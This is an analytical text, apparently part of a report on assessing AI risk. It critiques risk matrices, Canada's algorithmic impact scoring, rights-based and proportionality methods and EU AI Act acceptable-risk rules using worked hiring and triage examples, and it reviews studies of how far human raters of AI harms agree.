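Hazard B is in a higher likelihood band than hazard A and in the same severity band, so a matrix that gives these two cells different priorities will rank B above A. But B's risk is only about a quarter of A's, so a company that followed the matrix and had money to fix only one hazard would fix the wrong one.

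Moving the cut-offs would move the problem from these two hazards to others near the new boundaries. Risks within a cell can also differ greatly. In this example, the medium–medium cell contains risks from 0.01 to 0.25, a 25-fold range.

Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, decisions made with a matrix can be worse than random. Many AI systems probably have hazards like this. The CV software might misread a job title every day, which does little damage, and very occasionally shut out a whole group of applicants for months.

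*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, in which two fuel leaks are rated with a matrix from an older version of the military standard that Khlaaf adapts. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as frequent, but the first rates as medium because a single ounce is negligible, while the second rates as high. Over a week, however, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds and the second only 10. The same mistake is easy to make with software that slightly harms each of a very large number of people.

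Some organisations replace the words with numbers and multiply them, so a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 give a risk score of 6. Krisper objects that these numbers only put things in order, like places in a race. A severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2, so it is unclear what the 6 means. FMEA has the same problem, because engineers multiply a severity rank by other ranks, including one for how easily they can detect the failure. Krisper points out that being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. Detection does reduce the harm, though, if someone then acts in time.

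Krisper would replace matrices with quantitative methods. Assessors would estimate a plausible range for each input, simulate many possible outcomes, and plot the chance that losses exceed any given amount. This avoids the problems with bands and shows the uncertainty. It is a good way to estimate the money a company might lose in lawsuits, but it is much harder to apply to harms to the applicants, because a lost job and a loss of privacy have no obvious common unit. Made-up ranges would also produce a precise-looking curve with little evidence to support it.

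Matrices seem most useful for a rough first sort, when some hazards are hundreds of times larger than others. Cox advises using them with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Organisations may not follow this advice. JPT's *Risk management*, an article from the oil industry, summarises a review of 30 papers that promoted matrices as best practice. Most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, and the reviewers found no scientific method for setting the ranges. Different people may also put the same hazard in different cells, and researchers have tested this with AI risks.

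### Canada's points system

Canada's government uses points instead of a matrix. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and then publishes the result.

The 65 risk questions cover six areas. The maximum scores are 22 points for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for the impact on people and the environment, and 55 for the data, which adds up to 169. Another 41 questions ask about mitigation, such as consultations, data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy, for up to 77 points. The risk score, as a percentage of its maximum, determines the impact level:

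| Level | Impact | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25 per cent |
| II | Moderate | 26–50 per cent |
| III | High | 51–75 per cent |
| IV | Very high | 76–100 per cent |

If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. This rule was still in force in the May 2026 version. Suppose a system has 98 risk points, or 58 per cent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80 per cent, the deduction reduces the risk score to 83.3 points, or 49.3 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III. The level depends on the department's answers, and the department does not have to measure how often the system makes mistakes.

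The level determines what the department must do next, including the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions. Level I has few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage benefit claims show 30 risk points, no deduction and a rating of Level I, with no peer review required.

The deduction is defensible because it rewards departments for planning safeguards early, and because a department with good safeguards may need fewer extra ones. However, Mantelero (2024) objects in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that no evidence supports the figures of 80 and 15 per cent. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire used the same percentages with different maximum scores, 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, and it would be surprising if the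 same percentages were right for both versions.

Adding up points across areas creates another problem. A system with the worst possible score on all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would have 52 of 169 points, or 31 per cent, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact". A real system with such serious effects would almost certainly score points in other areas too, but its level would then depend heavily on factors such as the source and security classification of its data.

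Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, it means a department that has investigated less can end up with a lower risk score.

### Rating each right separately

Mantelero's method assesses one fundamental right at a time, without adding up points. Assessors judge likelihood from how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity from how grave it would be and how much effort it would take to reverse. They then combine likelihood and severity in a four-by-four matrix to rate the risk to that right as low, medium, high or very high.

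Mantelero's 2026 note for EU-funded researchers takes the same approach and, as Rijo reports, does not convert the ratings into numbers. For the CV software, assessors might rate the risk to non-discrimination as high, because the software ranks every applicant and people who miss out on a job this way rarely find out why. They might rate the risk to privacy as low, because the company already collects CVs, but this would not offset the high rating because the ratings are not averaged.

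The note also explains why a data-protection assessment is not a good substitute. Such an assessment should in principle cover other rights, but according to Rijo's account of the note, assessors pay them limited attention and justify their conclusions in data-protection terms. For example, a company could describe in detail how long it stores CVs but write very little about who gets an interview.

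The method still has the weaknesses of the risk matrix. Assessors have to choose between "medium" and "high", and they combine bands to get the likelihood and the severity, then again to get the final rating, so a borderline choice early on can change the result. Separate ratings also don't settle what to do when protecting one right harms another, for example when the company needs data on applicants' ethnicity to check for discrimination.

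Scenario-based methods deal with such conflicts more directly. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues proposed one for the AI Act in 2024. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), which Novelli co-wrote, sets out a conceptual basis for this kind of assessment. Assessors divide a broad scenario, such as AI in law enforcement, into specific ones, such as facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence. For each scenario, they ask which legal obligations the system might breach and which rights it might damage. If rights conflict, they weigh them by proportionality, a legal test of whether the benefit to one right justifies the harm to another. They can revise the conclusion when new facts come in.

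"AI in recruitment" is too broad a scenario to assess for the CV software. A ranking that a recruiter reads alongside the CVs affects applicants differently from automatic rejection of the bottom half, so the company should assess the two as separate scenarios. This approach fits well with Khlaaf's operational design domain. Its weakness is that proportionality depends on legal judgement. Ferrigno and colleagues describe their framework as qualitative and leave a formal model and algorithms to future work, so two lawyers could follow it carefully and still disagree.

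### Building an assurance case

Unlike a score or rating alone, an assurance case gives reasons to believe its conclusion. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Safety engineers write assurance cases for complex systems, and Khlaaf recommends them alongside hazard analysis because serious problems can arise from how parts of a system interact.

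An assurance case breaks one main claim into parts that are specific enough to test. For the CV software, the main claim might be that equally qualified Black and white men have a fair chance of reaching the shortlist for accounting jobs at this company. A complete case would also cover other groups and harms. The table breaks the claim into five parts, with invented evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
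|---|---|
| Comparing the two groups' selection rates is a suitable measure of fairness here. | A legal opinion and a consultation with applicants |
| The shortlist is fair if the lower rate is at least 80 per cent of the higher one. | The "four-fifths rule", a common rule of thumb in US employment practice |
| The software meets this limit. | Tests on 1,000 job advertisements, with an average ratio of 0.85 |
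| The tests resemble the company's real hiring. | A comparison of the test CVs with last year's applications |
| Recruiters use the ranking as intended. | Training records and a sample of hiring decisions |

The main claim depends on all five supporting claims, so it loses its support if any one of them fails.

Two products with the same average test result of 0.85 can behave very differently. One might have a ratio of 0.85 for every advertisement. Another might have 0.95 for seven out of ten advertisements and about 0.62 for the other three, so it breaks the limit 30 per cent of the time even though its average looks like a pass.

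In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 21 metrics that researchers use to test hiring tools for fairness. They classified 20 of them as measures of how severe the unfairness is, not how likely it is. The other metric estimates how well someone could guess a protected characteristic, such as gender, from an applicant's other data. Of 28 evaluations that used these metrics, 21 gave single figures without showing how much the results varied.

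The classification slightly underrates the metrics. Researchers can calculate almost any of them many times and count how often the result crosses a limit. Wilson and colleagues do this with data from a 2024 study in which Wilson and Caliskan had language models rank CVs for real job advertisements. The CVs showed equal qualifications but carried names that signalled different races and genders. For one model, GritLM, the average ratio between Black and white men in the top 50 places was 0.763. In individual tests it ranged from 0.042, with one group almost entirely missing, to 1.0, which is parity. It fell below 0.8 in 55 per cent of tests.

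If the CV software ran on this model, the claim that it meets the limit would fail. The main claim would also fail, unless the company could justify a different limit.

The four-fifths rule comes from legal tradition, and Wilson and colleagues note that no empirical evidence shows 0.8 to be a better limit than 0.7 or 0.9. They repeated the analysis with a limit of about 0.67, which corresponds to 50 places split 20 to 30, the point at which they count a difference as statistically significant. The share of harmful results fell from 55 to 21 per cent, although the model and the data were the same.

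The choice of limit should also allow for chance. Suppose a lottery picks 50 people from 40 Black men and 40 white men. It favours nobody, but random variation will make it break the four-fifths rule about a quarter of the time. The ratio of the two groups' selection rates will fall below 0.67 only about 1 per cent of the time. A supplier whose software breaks the four-fifths rule in 25 per cent of such tests could fairly say that a lottery does no better. The supplier could not say this if the ratio fell below 0.67 in 21 per cent of tests. An assurance case should therefore state both the limit and how often an unbiased process would break it. How often the software may break the limit is a separate decision about acceptable risk.

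Someone could also argue that selection rates are the wrong measure. They work well in these tests because the candidates are designed to be equally qualified. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, and software that shortlists both groups at the same rate might still make more mistakes about one of them. Other fairness measures would detect this, but they can conflict with each other, so the company has to explain its choice of measure.

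Wilson and colleagues report a narrow statistical margin for the 55 per cent figure, from 54.1 to 56.7 per cent, but it applies only to similar tests. They rate the knowledge behind their assessment as weak, partly because the tests simplify how CVs vary and leave out human review. They suggest a wider range, from about 20 to 57 per cent, to reflect the disagreement over the threshold. This range conveys the uncertainty better than a single number, but it still doesn't account for the difference between an experiment and a company's hiring process.

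Wilson and colleagues also propose a one-page "AI Risk Report Card" that describes the severity of a harm, how much the results vary and how strong the underlying knowledge is. The sample card rates GritLM's CV screening as "very high risk" based on moderate harm and high uncertainty. Keeping the three descriptions separate lets a manager see whether more testing would help. The overall label has the familiar weakness of verbal bands, and they have not yet tested whether readers understand the card.

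Training records show that recruiters attended a course, but not that they read the CVs further down the list or notice when the ranking is wrong. To support the claim that they do, the company could give recruiters some rankings with deliberate errors and count how many they correct. It could also limit its main claim to the software's performance in tests, which would be easier to defend but would no longer cover what happens to applicants.

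## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Someone has to choose a risk limit before a supplier can show that its system stays within it. That choice depends on a criterion for acceptable risk, and different criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same figures.

Suppose an emergency department is considering a triage tool that ranks patients by urgency, using their vital signs and the notes a nurse types at the desk. Each year 1,000 patients arrive who need urgent treatment. Today nurses do the ranking, and 100 of these patients are ranked too low and treated dangerously late. With the tool, that would happen to 60. The tool would also shorten the wait for patients with minor problems.

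The tool works badly for patients who need an interpreter, because nurses write shorter notes about them. Of the 100 urgent patients in this group, 10 face a dangerous delay today and 16 would with the tool.

The hospital could add three safeguards. A nurse could check every patient whom the tool ranks as non-urgent, for €1 million a year. Staff could repeat the vital-sign measurements in the waiting room every half hour, for another €2 million. A doctor could also examine everyone on arrival, for another €10 million, but this would use up all the waiting time the tool saves. The table shows invented figures for the number of dangerous delays per year.

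| Set-up | Yearly cost of safeguards | All 1,000 urgent patients | The 100 who need an interpreter | The other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses without the tool | – | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Tool alone | €0 | 60 | 16 | 44 |
| Tool with nurse checks | €1 million | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Tool with nurse checks and repeat measurements | €3 million | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| Tool with all three safeguards | €13 million | 25 | 13 | 12 |

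### Six rules and their verdicts

The hospital could apply at least six different rules to these figures. Some rules compare costs with harms, so suppose the hospital values preventing one dangerous delay at €100,000.

| Rule | What the hospital must add before it uses the tool | Delays that remain |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | All three safeguards | 25 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Nurse checks and repeat measurements | 30 |
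| Reasonableness, with costs and harms weighed equally | Nurse checks | 40 |
| Benefit-risk ratio | Nurse checks and repeat measurements | 30 |
| Fixed threshold of 5 per cent | Nurse checks | 40 |
| No group may face more danger than today | No safeguard is enough, so the hospital can't use the tool | 100 |

Under a strict "as far as possible" rule, cost doesn't matter. A hospital that could not afford €13 million would have to do without the tool, and 100 patients a year would still face dangerous delays, even though spending €1 million would have cut that number to 40.

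Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* compares this rule with several alternatives, including "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under ALARP, an organisation must generally adopt a safeguard unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The nurse checks prevent 20 delays, worth €2 million, for €1 million. The repeat measurements prevent 10 delays, worth €1 million, for €2 million, so they cost more than they save, but probably not grossly more. The doctor prevents 5 delays, worth €500,000, for €10 million, which is 20 times their value. ALARP has no agreed figure for "gross", and some practitioners accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater.

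Reasonableness comes from negligence law. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. If the hospital gives costs and harms equal weight, only the nurse checks are worth their cost. But judges rarely calculate like this, because they seldom have precise probabilities and values. They look for obvious disproportion between costs and harms, so a court might expect the repeat measurements too.

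EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio, and the overall balance must also be acceptable. For example, lowering an electrosurgical unit's power could make it safer, but below a certain level it would no longer work. For the triage tool, suppose clinicians decide that losing the shorter waits would be worse than five dangerous delays. The rule then doesn't require the hospital to have a doctor examine everyone on arrival. If the hospital found a way to do this without slowing the queue, the rule would require it even if it cost €10 million a year, while ALARP would not.

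A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to check. If the limit is 5 per cent of urgent patients facing a dangerous delay, the tool fails on its own (6 per cent) but passes with nurse checks (4 per cent). But the rate for nurses without the tool is 10 per cent, so a hospital that could not pay for the checks would have to keep relying on nurses alone, which is more dangerous than using the tool alone.

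The last rule treats equal protection as a right that the hospital may not trade for benefits to others. Every version of the tool puts patients who need an interpreter in more danger than they face today. The gains for the other 900 patients are irrelevant under this rule, however large.

### What principles leave open

The hospital can't determine from ethical principles which of these rules to use. One person could cite the principle of avoiding harm to argue for the strictest safeguards, and another could cite the principle of doing good to argue for launching quickly. A third could object to both on grounds of justice, because patients who need an interpreter would be worse off.

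Disagreements like this are one reason why Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns against celebrating the apparent consensus on AI ethics. The principles closely resemble the four classic ones of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argues that they hide deep political and normative disagreement. Medicine also has four things that AI development lacks:

- common aims and fiduciary duties, meaning duties to put someone else's interests first;
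- a professional history with established norms;
- proven methods for turning principles into practice;
- strong legal and professional accountability.

The triage tool would involve both nurses and engineers in the same decision. A nurse who ranks a patient has a professional duty to that patient and can lose the right to practise for breaching it, whereas an engineer who adjusts the ranking software mainly answers to an employer.

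The EU has since taken some action on accountability through the AI Act. The assessment methods in the previous section are attempts to turn principles into practice, though few are supported by much evidence. The lack of common aims is harder to fix. The supplier and the patients both want the tool to work, but they may disagree about whether to spend another €2 million on making it safer.

### The dispute over medical devices

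The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the phrase closely follows EU medical-device law, but the draft left out that law's definition, under which reducing risks must not worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Without that limit, the draft seemed to require providers to keep reducing risks even if their systems became less useful.

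The Commission had interpreted the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to EN ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, because the standard treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP and so allowed manufacturers to consider costs. The standards organisation ISO then worked with the Commission on a clarification. In Europe, manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

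Manufacturers can almost always add one more safeguard, so they needed to know when they could stop. An industry group for notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, reported that the change had made this uncertain. Some consultants told clients who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk that "you should create a separate document for that purpose". A manufacturer that followed this advice would still weigh safety against money, but in a file the certifier might never see, so the strict rule could make assessments less honest without making devices safer.

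In practice, manufacturers now show they have reduced risks as far as possible by using "state-of-the-art" measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find this term vague to the point of being circular, since it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or define it. For medical devices, the term seems to mean something like current good practice in the industry.

If AI regulators used the same test, large technology companies could move the limit by changing their own practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepts to keep up with OpenAI. They concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but argue that competition is not a principled reason to accept more risk.

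They prefer reasonableness because it lets providers weigh costs and benefits openly. Very expensive safeguards can make a useful product unavailable, and safeguards can also make a product less useful. They give the example of a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, which would prevent many accidents but leave cars of little use. They also think providers should not have to spend much on insignificant risks.

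One objection is that a company has a financial interest in concluding that a safeguard costs too much. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge this and concede that "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not tolerate reckless companies. They would therefore give safety more weight than cost and resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, as ALARP does. They also want regulators and affected people to have a say.

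Giving safety more weight helps only if the company values the harm properly. Suppose the hospital values preventing a dangerous delay at €40,000 instead of €100,000. The nurse checks would prevent €800,000 worth of harm for €1 million, so a simple cost-benefit test would no longer require them. The repeat measurements would cost five times what they are worth, and the hospital might call that grossly disproportionate. If it did, ALARP would leave 40 dangerous delays a year instead of 30, even though the tool and the patients were the same.

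### The final wording of Article 9

The final Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", which replaces the earlier phrase "as far as possible" (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated text of July 2026). The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must still be "judged to be acceptable".

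This wording meets some of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's objections. They considered the European Parliament's proposed phrase, "technically feasible", an improvement because the Commission had no record of interpreting it literally. They also wanted limits on what providers must do. The final text restricts Article 9 to risks that providers can reasonably foresee and reduce, and it calls for measures that are "appropriate and targeted" and for "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures".

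The Parliament also wanted providers to weigh safeguards against a system's potential benefits and to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant, but neither proposal made it into Article 9. Lawmakers also dropped "reasonably" from the Parliament's wording that the residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, or how.

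The role of cost is also unclear. Suppose the triage tool's supplier could collect better training notes about patients who need an interpreter. Each year, this would cost €3 million and prevent three dangerous delays. It is technically feasible, so a strict reading of Article 9 could require it. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) interprets the article as a form of ALARP, under which providers can stop once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefits. If preventing a delay is valued at €100,000, the notes would cost ten times their benefit, so the supplier might not have to collect them.

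Teichmann's interpretation is sensible and close to what Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended. But Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, so the supplier can't be sure that an authority would agree.

### Should benefits count?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers criticises the AI Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Ebers argues that people accept risks to gain something, so nobody can tell which risks are acceptable by looking only at possible harms. Failing to use a good system also means losing its benefits.

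Ebers gives the example of medical AI systems that are more accurate than others but that nobody can fully explain. Under medical-device law, a manufacturer can argue that the benefits of such a system outweigh the risks of its opacity. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument.

In the triage example, 40 urgent patients a year face a dangerous delay when the tool is used with nurse checks, 60 fewer than under current practice. An assessor who considers only the tool's harms might find those 40 delays unacceptable and overlook the reduction. Ebers acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies that may prefer lighter regulation, but an assessment that ignored those 60 patients would still be hard to defend.

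However, Ebers may be too pessimistic about what the Act allows, because nothing in Article 9 forbids providers from considering benefits when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The bigger practical problem may be that providers have good reason to exaggerate benefits, so an assessor should ask for as much evidence of benefits as of harms.

Ebers also criticises the Act for protecting fundamental rights mainly through risk assessment. On this view, an activity either violates a right or does not, so it makes little sense to rank violations from trivial to serious. Risk analysis also tends to measure effects on society as a whole, which can hide severe harm to a few people. This complicates Ebers's case for weighing benefits, because if the hospital simply adds up gains and losses, the benefits to 900 patients will easily outweigh the harm to 100.

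### Testing whether a harm is proportionate

Courts often deal with conflicts between rights and other interests through a proportionality test. Ferrigno and colleagues describe four steps, which the hospital could apply to the tool with nurse checks:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The hospital wants to treat urgent patients sooner, which is clearly legitimate.
2. **Suitability.** The tool helps to achieve this aim, because it reduces dangerous delays from 100 to 40.
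3. **Necessity.** The hospital has to look for an equally effective option that does less harm to the right in question. It could let nurses keep ranking patients who need an interpreter and use the tool for everyone else. That would leave 10 delays in the first group and 25 in the second. The total of 35 is lower than 40, and nobody is in more danger than today. The original plan therefore fails this step.
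4. **Balance.** The benefits of the remaining option must outweigh the harm to the right.

A risk-benefit analysis would also favour 35 delays over 40, but only if someone had thought of this option. The necessity step requires the hospital to look for it. The new plan is still unequal, since 10 per cent of urgent patients who need an interpreter would face a dangerous delay, compared with less than 3 per cent of the others. The hospital would therefore have a reason to keep improving the tool.

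The two approaches differ more if the hospital cannot separate the groups, perhaps because staff learn who needs an interpreter only after the ranking. The tool with nurse checks would then prevent 65 delays among the 900 patients and cause 5 more among the 100. A simple sum gives a net benefit of 60 fewer delays. In the balancing step, a court could also consider whether the people who lose out already get worse care, and whether the hospital does anything to make up for it. The court might still approve the tool, but it would have to justify the harm to this group.

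Judgements like this can be hard to predict. Ferrigno and colleagues suggest "definitional balancing", in which the decision-maker also states a rule for future cases. In their example of facial recognition in law enforcement, privacy might give way if the technology clearly improves public safety and no less intrusive alternative exists. They also want safeguards such as bias audits and oversight.

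The hospital could make it a rule to use the tool only while no language group faces dangerous delays more often than it did with nurses alone. Staff could check this every few months, and other hospitals could use the same rule.

Some rights may not allow any balancing. Laux and colleagues note that the High-Level Expert Group's ethics guidelines treat certain rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the guidelines advise against going ahead with the system in that form. A somewhat higher risk of delay probably does not rule out a trade-off, since anti-discrimination law usually allows organisations to justify some indirect disadvantages. A tool that deliberately ranked patients lower because of their ethnicity would be a very different case.

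### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

If the supplier decides that 40 dangerous delays a year are acceptable and declares that its tool complies with the AI Act, it is not obvious that patients should trust the tool. This is the main concern of Laux and colleagues, who object that the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

The draft left most of these value-laden decisions to developers. If the supplier's judgement also determines whether the tool counts as trustworthy, patients are expected to rely on a trade-off they had no part in making. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic and contrast it with one that involves the public.

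They also warn that people's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is. In studies they reviewed, people tended to trust AI more when a human remained involved in the decision. The hospital could exploit this by having a nurse approve every ranking without enough time to check any of them, which might reassure patients without making them safer.

Defenders of the Act could reply that risk management under Article 9 continues after launch, so the Act does not treat trustworthiness as something a provider establishes once. This answers part of the objection, although the provider runs the process itself.

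Another reply is that the Act aims to make AI trustworthy, not to increase people's trust in it. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal concerning human trust. However, the Act also aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and patients who distrust a triage tool may well refuse to cooperate with it.

The most persuasive reply builds on the idea, from *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, that certification can serve as a proxy for trustworthiness. Patients already rely on such proxies when a hospital X-rays them. But certification works only if the people who check the system are independent. Laux and colleagues point out that notified bodies charge fees and that providers seem free to choose among them, so these bodies have a reason to be lenient with repeat customers. Providers that assess themselves have an even clearer conflict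 of interest.

### Who should decide

Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that the Commission once called judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility". But under the AI Act, a company usually makes this judgement first. The triage tool's supplier knows its software well, but it profits from selling the tool and does not bear the harm when a patient waits too long.

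The other candidates have weaknesses too. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, standards bodies consist mostly of technology-industry insiders with little experience of human rights, and civil-society groups often lack the money or status to influence them. Judges have the constitutional authority to weigh rights and interests, but they can struggle with trade-offs in the design of complex systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to work with civil society to issue detailed guidance. This seems the best of these options for setting general limits, although a regulator in Brussels will lack local knowledge, such as how many interpreters a particular hospital employs.

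Laux and colleagues draw on political theory to argue that experts' greater knowledge does not automatically entitle them to more political power. A statistician can estimate how many patients will face a delay, but has no special authority to decide whether it is fair to accept five more delays in one group in exchange for 65 fewer in another. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* explains that one way to give the public a role would be to put laypeople on a board that assesses AI risks.

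Affected people can also contribute knowledge that the experts lack. Patients who need an interpreter might explain that they leave out embarrassing symptoms when a relative translates. The hospital could then provide a professional interpreter at the desk, which might reduce delays more cheaply than another round of checks. Patients could also tell the hospital whether they would prefer a nurse to rank them.

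Public participation has limits, though, because popular preferences can conflict with people's rights. In one study that Laux and colleagues reviewed, respondents were more troubled when an algorithm failed to flag a future offender than when it flagged someone who would not offend. Many criminal-law systems instead give priority to protecting innocent people from punishment.

A patient board at the hospital could have a similar problem. If its membership matched the hospital's mix of urgent patients, nine out of ten members would belong to the group that benefits from the tool, and they could outvote the others. The hospital could reserve seats for people who need an interpreter and rule out any plan that puts them in more danger than they face today. The board could then decide how much to spend on further safeguards, preferably before the supplier presents its test results.

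## Experiments with people who assess AI risk

A limit on acceptable risk is of little use if assessors can't agree on how large a risk is. Researchers have measured how closely independent assessors' ratings of AI risks match (inter-rater agreement) and tested whether templates, decision trees and AI assistants improve assessments.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two assessors rate the same, but it can mislead. Suppose two assessors rate the same 100 hazards of the hospital's triage tool, and each rates 10 as high and 90 as low. They agree that 2 hazards are high and 82 are low, so their agreement is 84 per cent. If they had assigned the same numbers of high and low ratings at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

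Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The low kappa is fair here, because only 2 of the 10 hazards that worry one assessor also worry the other. When a scale has several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one.

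For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things rated rather than between the raters. Suppose one assessor gives three systems 1, 2 and 3 points, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the systems identically, but the second assessor's scores are always two points higher. The variance between the systems is 1 and the variance between the assessors is 2, so the ICC is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33.

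Both statistics tend to fall when the items are very similar. If all the systems are about equally safe, even small differences between assessors will outweigh the differences between systems.

### Rating harms that have not happened

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people at Google to list harms that four AI features might cause, including an article summariser and a maths tutor. The participants listed 895 different harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of them authors of the paper, then rated each harm's likelihood and severity on four-point scales, with three raters for each harm.

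The average quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, though a figure caption in the paper gives 0.11 and 0.10. For severity, the kappa for individual pairs of raters ranged from −0.23 to 0.31. One harm was that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. Its three raters gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

Most cases were less extreme. In the published sample, all three raters gave 7 of the 21 harms listed for an email summariser a likelihood of 3. When so many ratings are the same, kappa can be low even though the raters often agree. But the ratings still did little to separate the more serious harms from the less serious ones.

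Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' backgrounds and experience shaped their judgements. The sparse descriptions may also have contributed, because the raters saw the summariser's prompt and were told that it was part of a text editor, but not who would use it. A rater who pictured a newsroom would probably worry more about journalists than one who pictured students. A clear operational design domain might have reduced this problem.

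Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave their raters more guidance in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They were given written descriptions of the points on each five-point scale and practised together for 90 minutes before rating.

The ICC for a single rater was 0.16 for likelihood of harm and 0.19 for severity. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to 0.37 for likelihood and 0.41 for severity. The standard formula for averaged ratings implies that reaching 0.75 would require about 16 psychiatrists for likelihood and about 13 for severity, which few organisations could afford.

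The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues interviewed them afterwards and attribute the disagreement to differing clinical views. One first considered direct harm, another whether a response would encourage someone to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture.

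The clearest example is a separate rating of how well the chatbot explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, so 332 of the 360 responses got a 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. This psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2.

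Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, because experts would have to give up defensible views and might just conform to the group. This is a good reason not to hide the disagreement in an average. However, a company could settle this particular dispute by deciding whether its chatbot must say it is an AI and putting that in the rating instructions. That would make the ratings more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the rule protects patients.

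The evidence that clinical views explain the harm ratings is weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how consistent their own ratings would be over time. The harm ratings were also fairly close together, deviating from their mean by an average of 0.36 to 0.55 points depending on which model wrote the response, so the low ICC may partly reflect how similar the responses were. Jafari and colleagues also describe 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, so the strictest psychiatrist's average harm rating of more than 4.7 could mean that the responses seemed very dangerous or almost harmless. This ambiguity affects the explanation for the agreement figures but not the figures themselves.

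The psychiatrists also barely distinguished likelihood from severity. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. This is a problem for any method that combines the two ratings in a matrix, because the assessor may be entering one general impression twice.

### Checking for safeguards

Assessors agreed much more in a test reported in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026). Two people scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source projects for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. Instructions told them which files to inspect and what each score from 0 to 3 required. For example, they checked specified files to see whether a project fixed the exact versions of the outside software it relied on. They scored a control 0 if they found no evidence of it.

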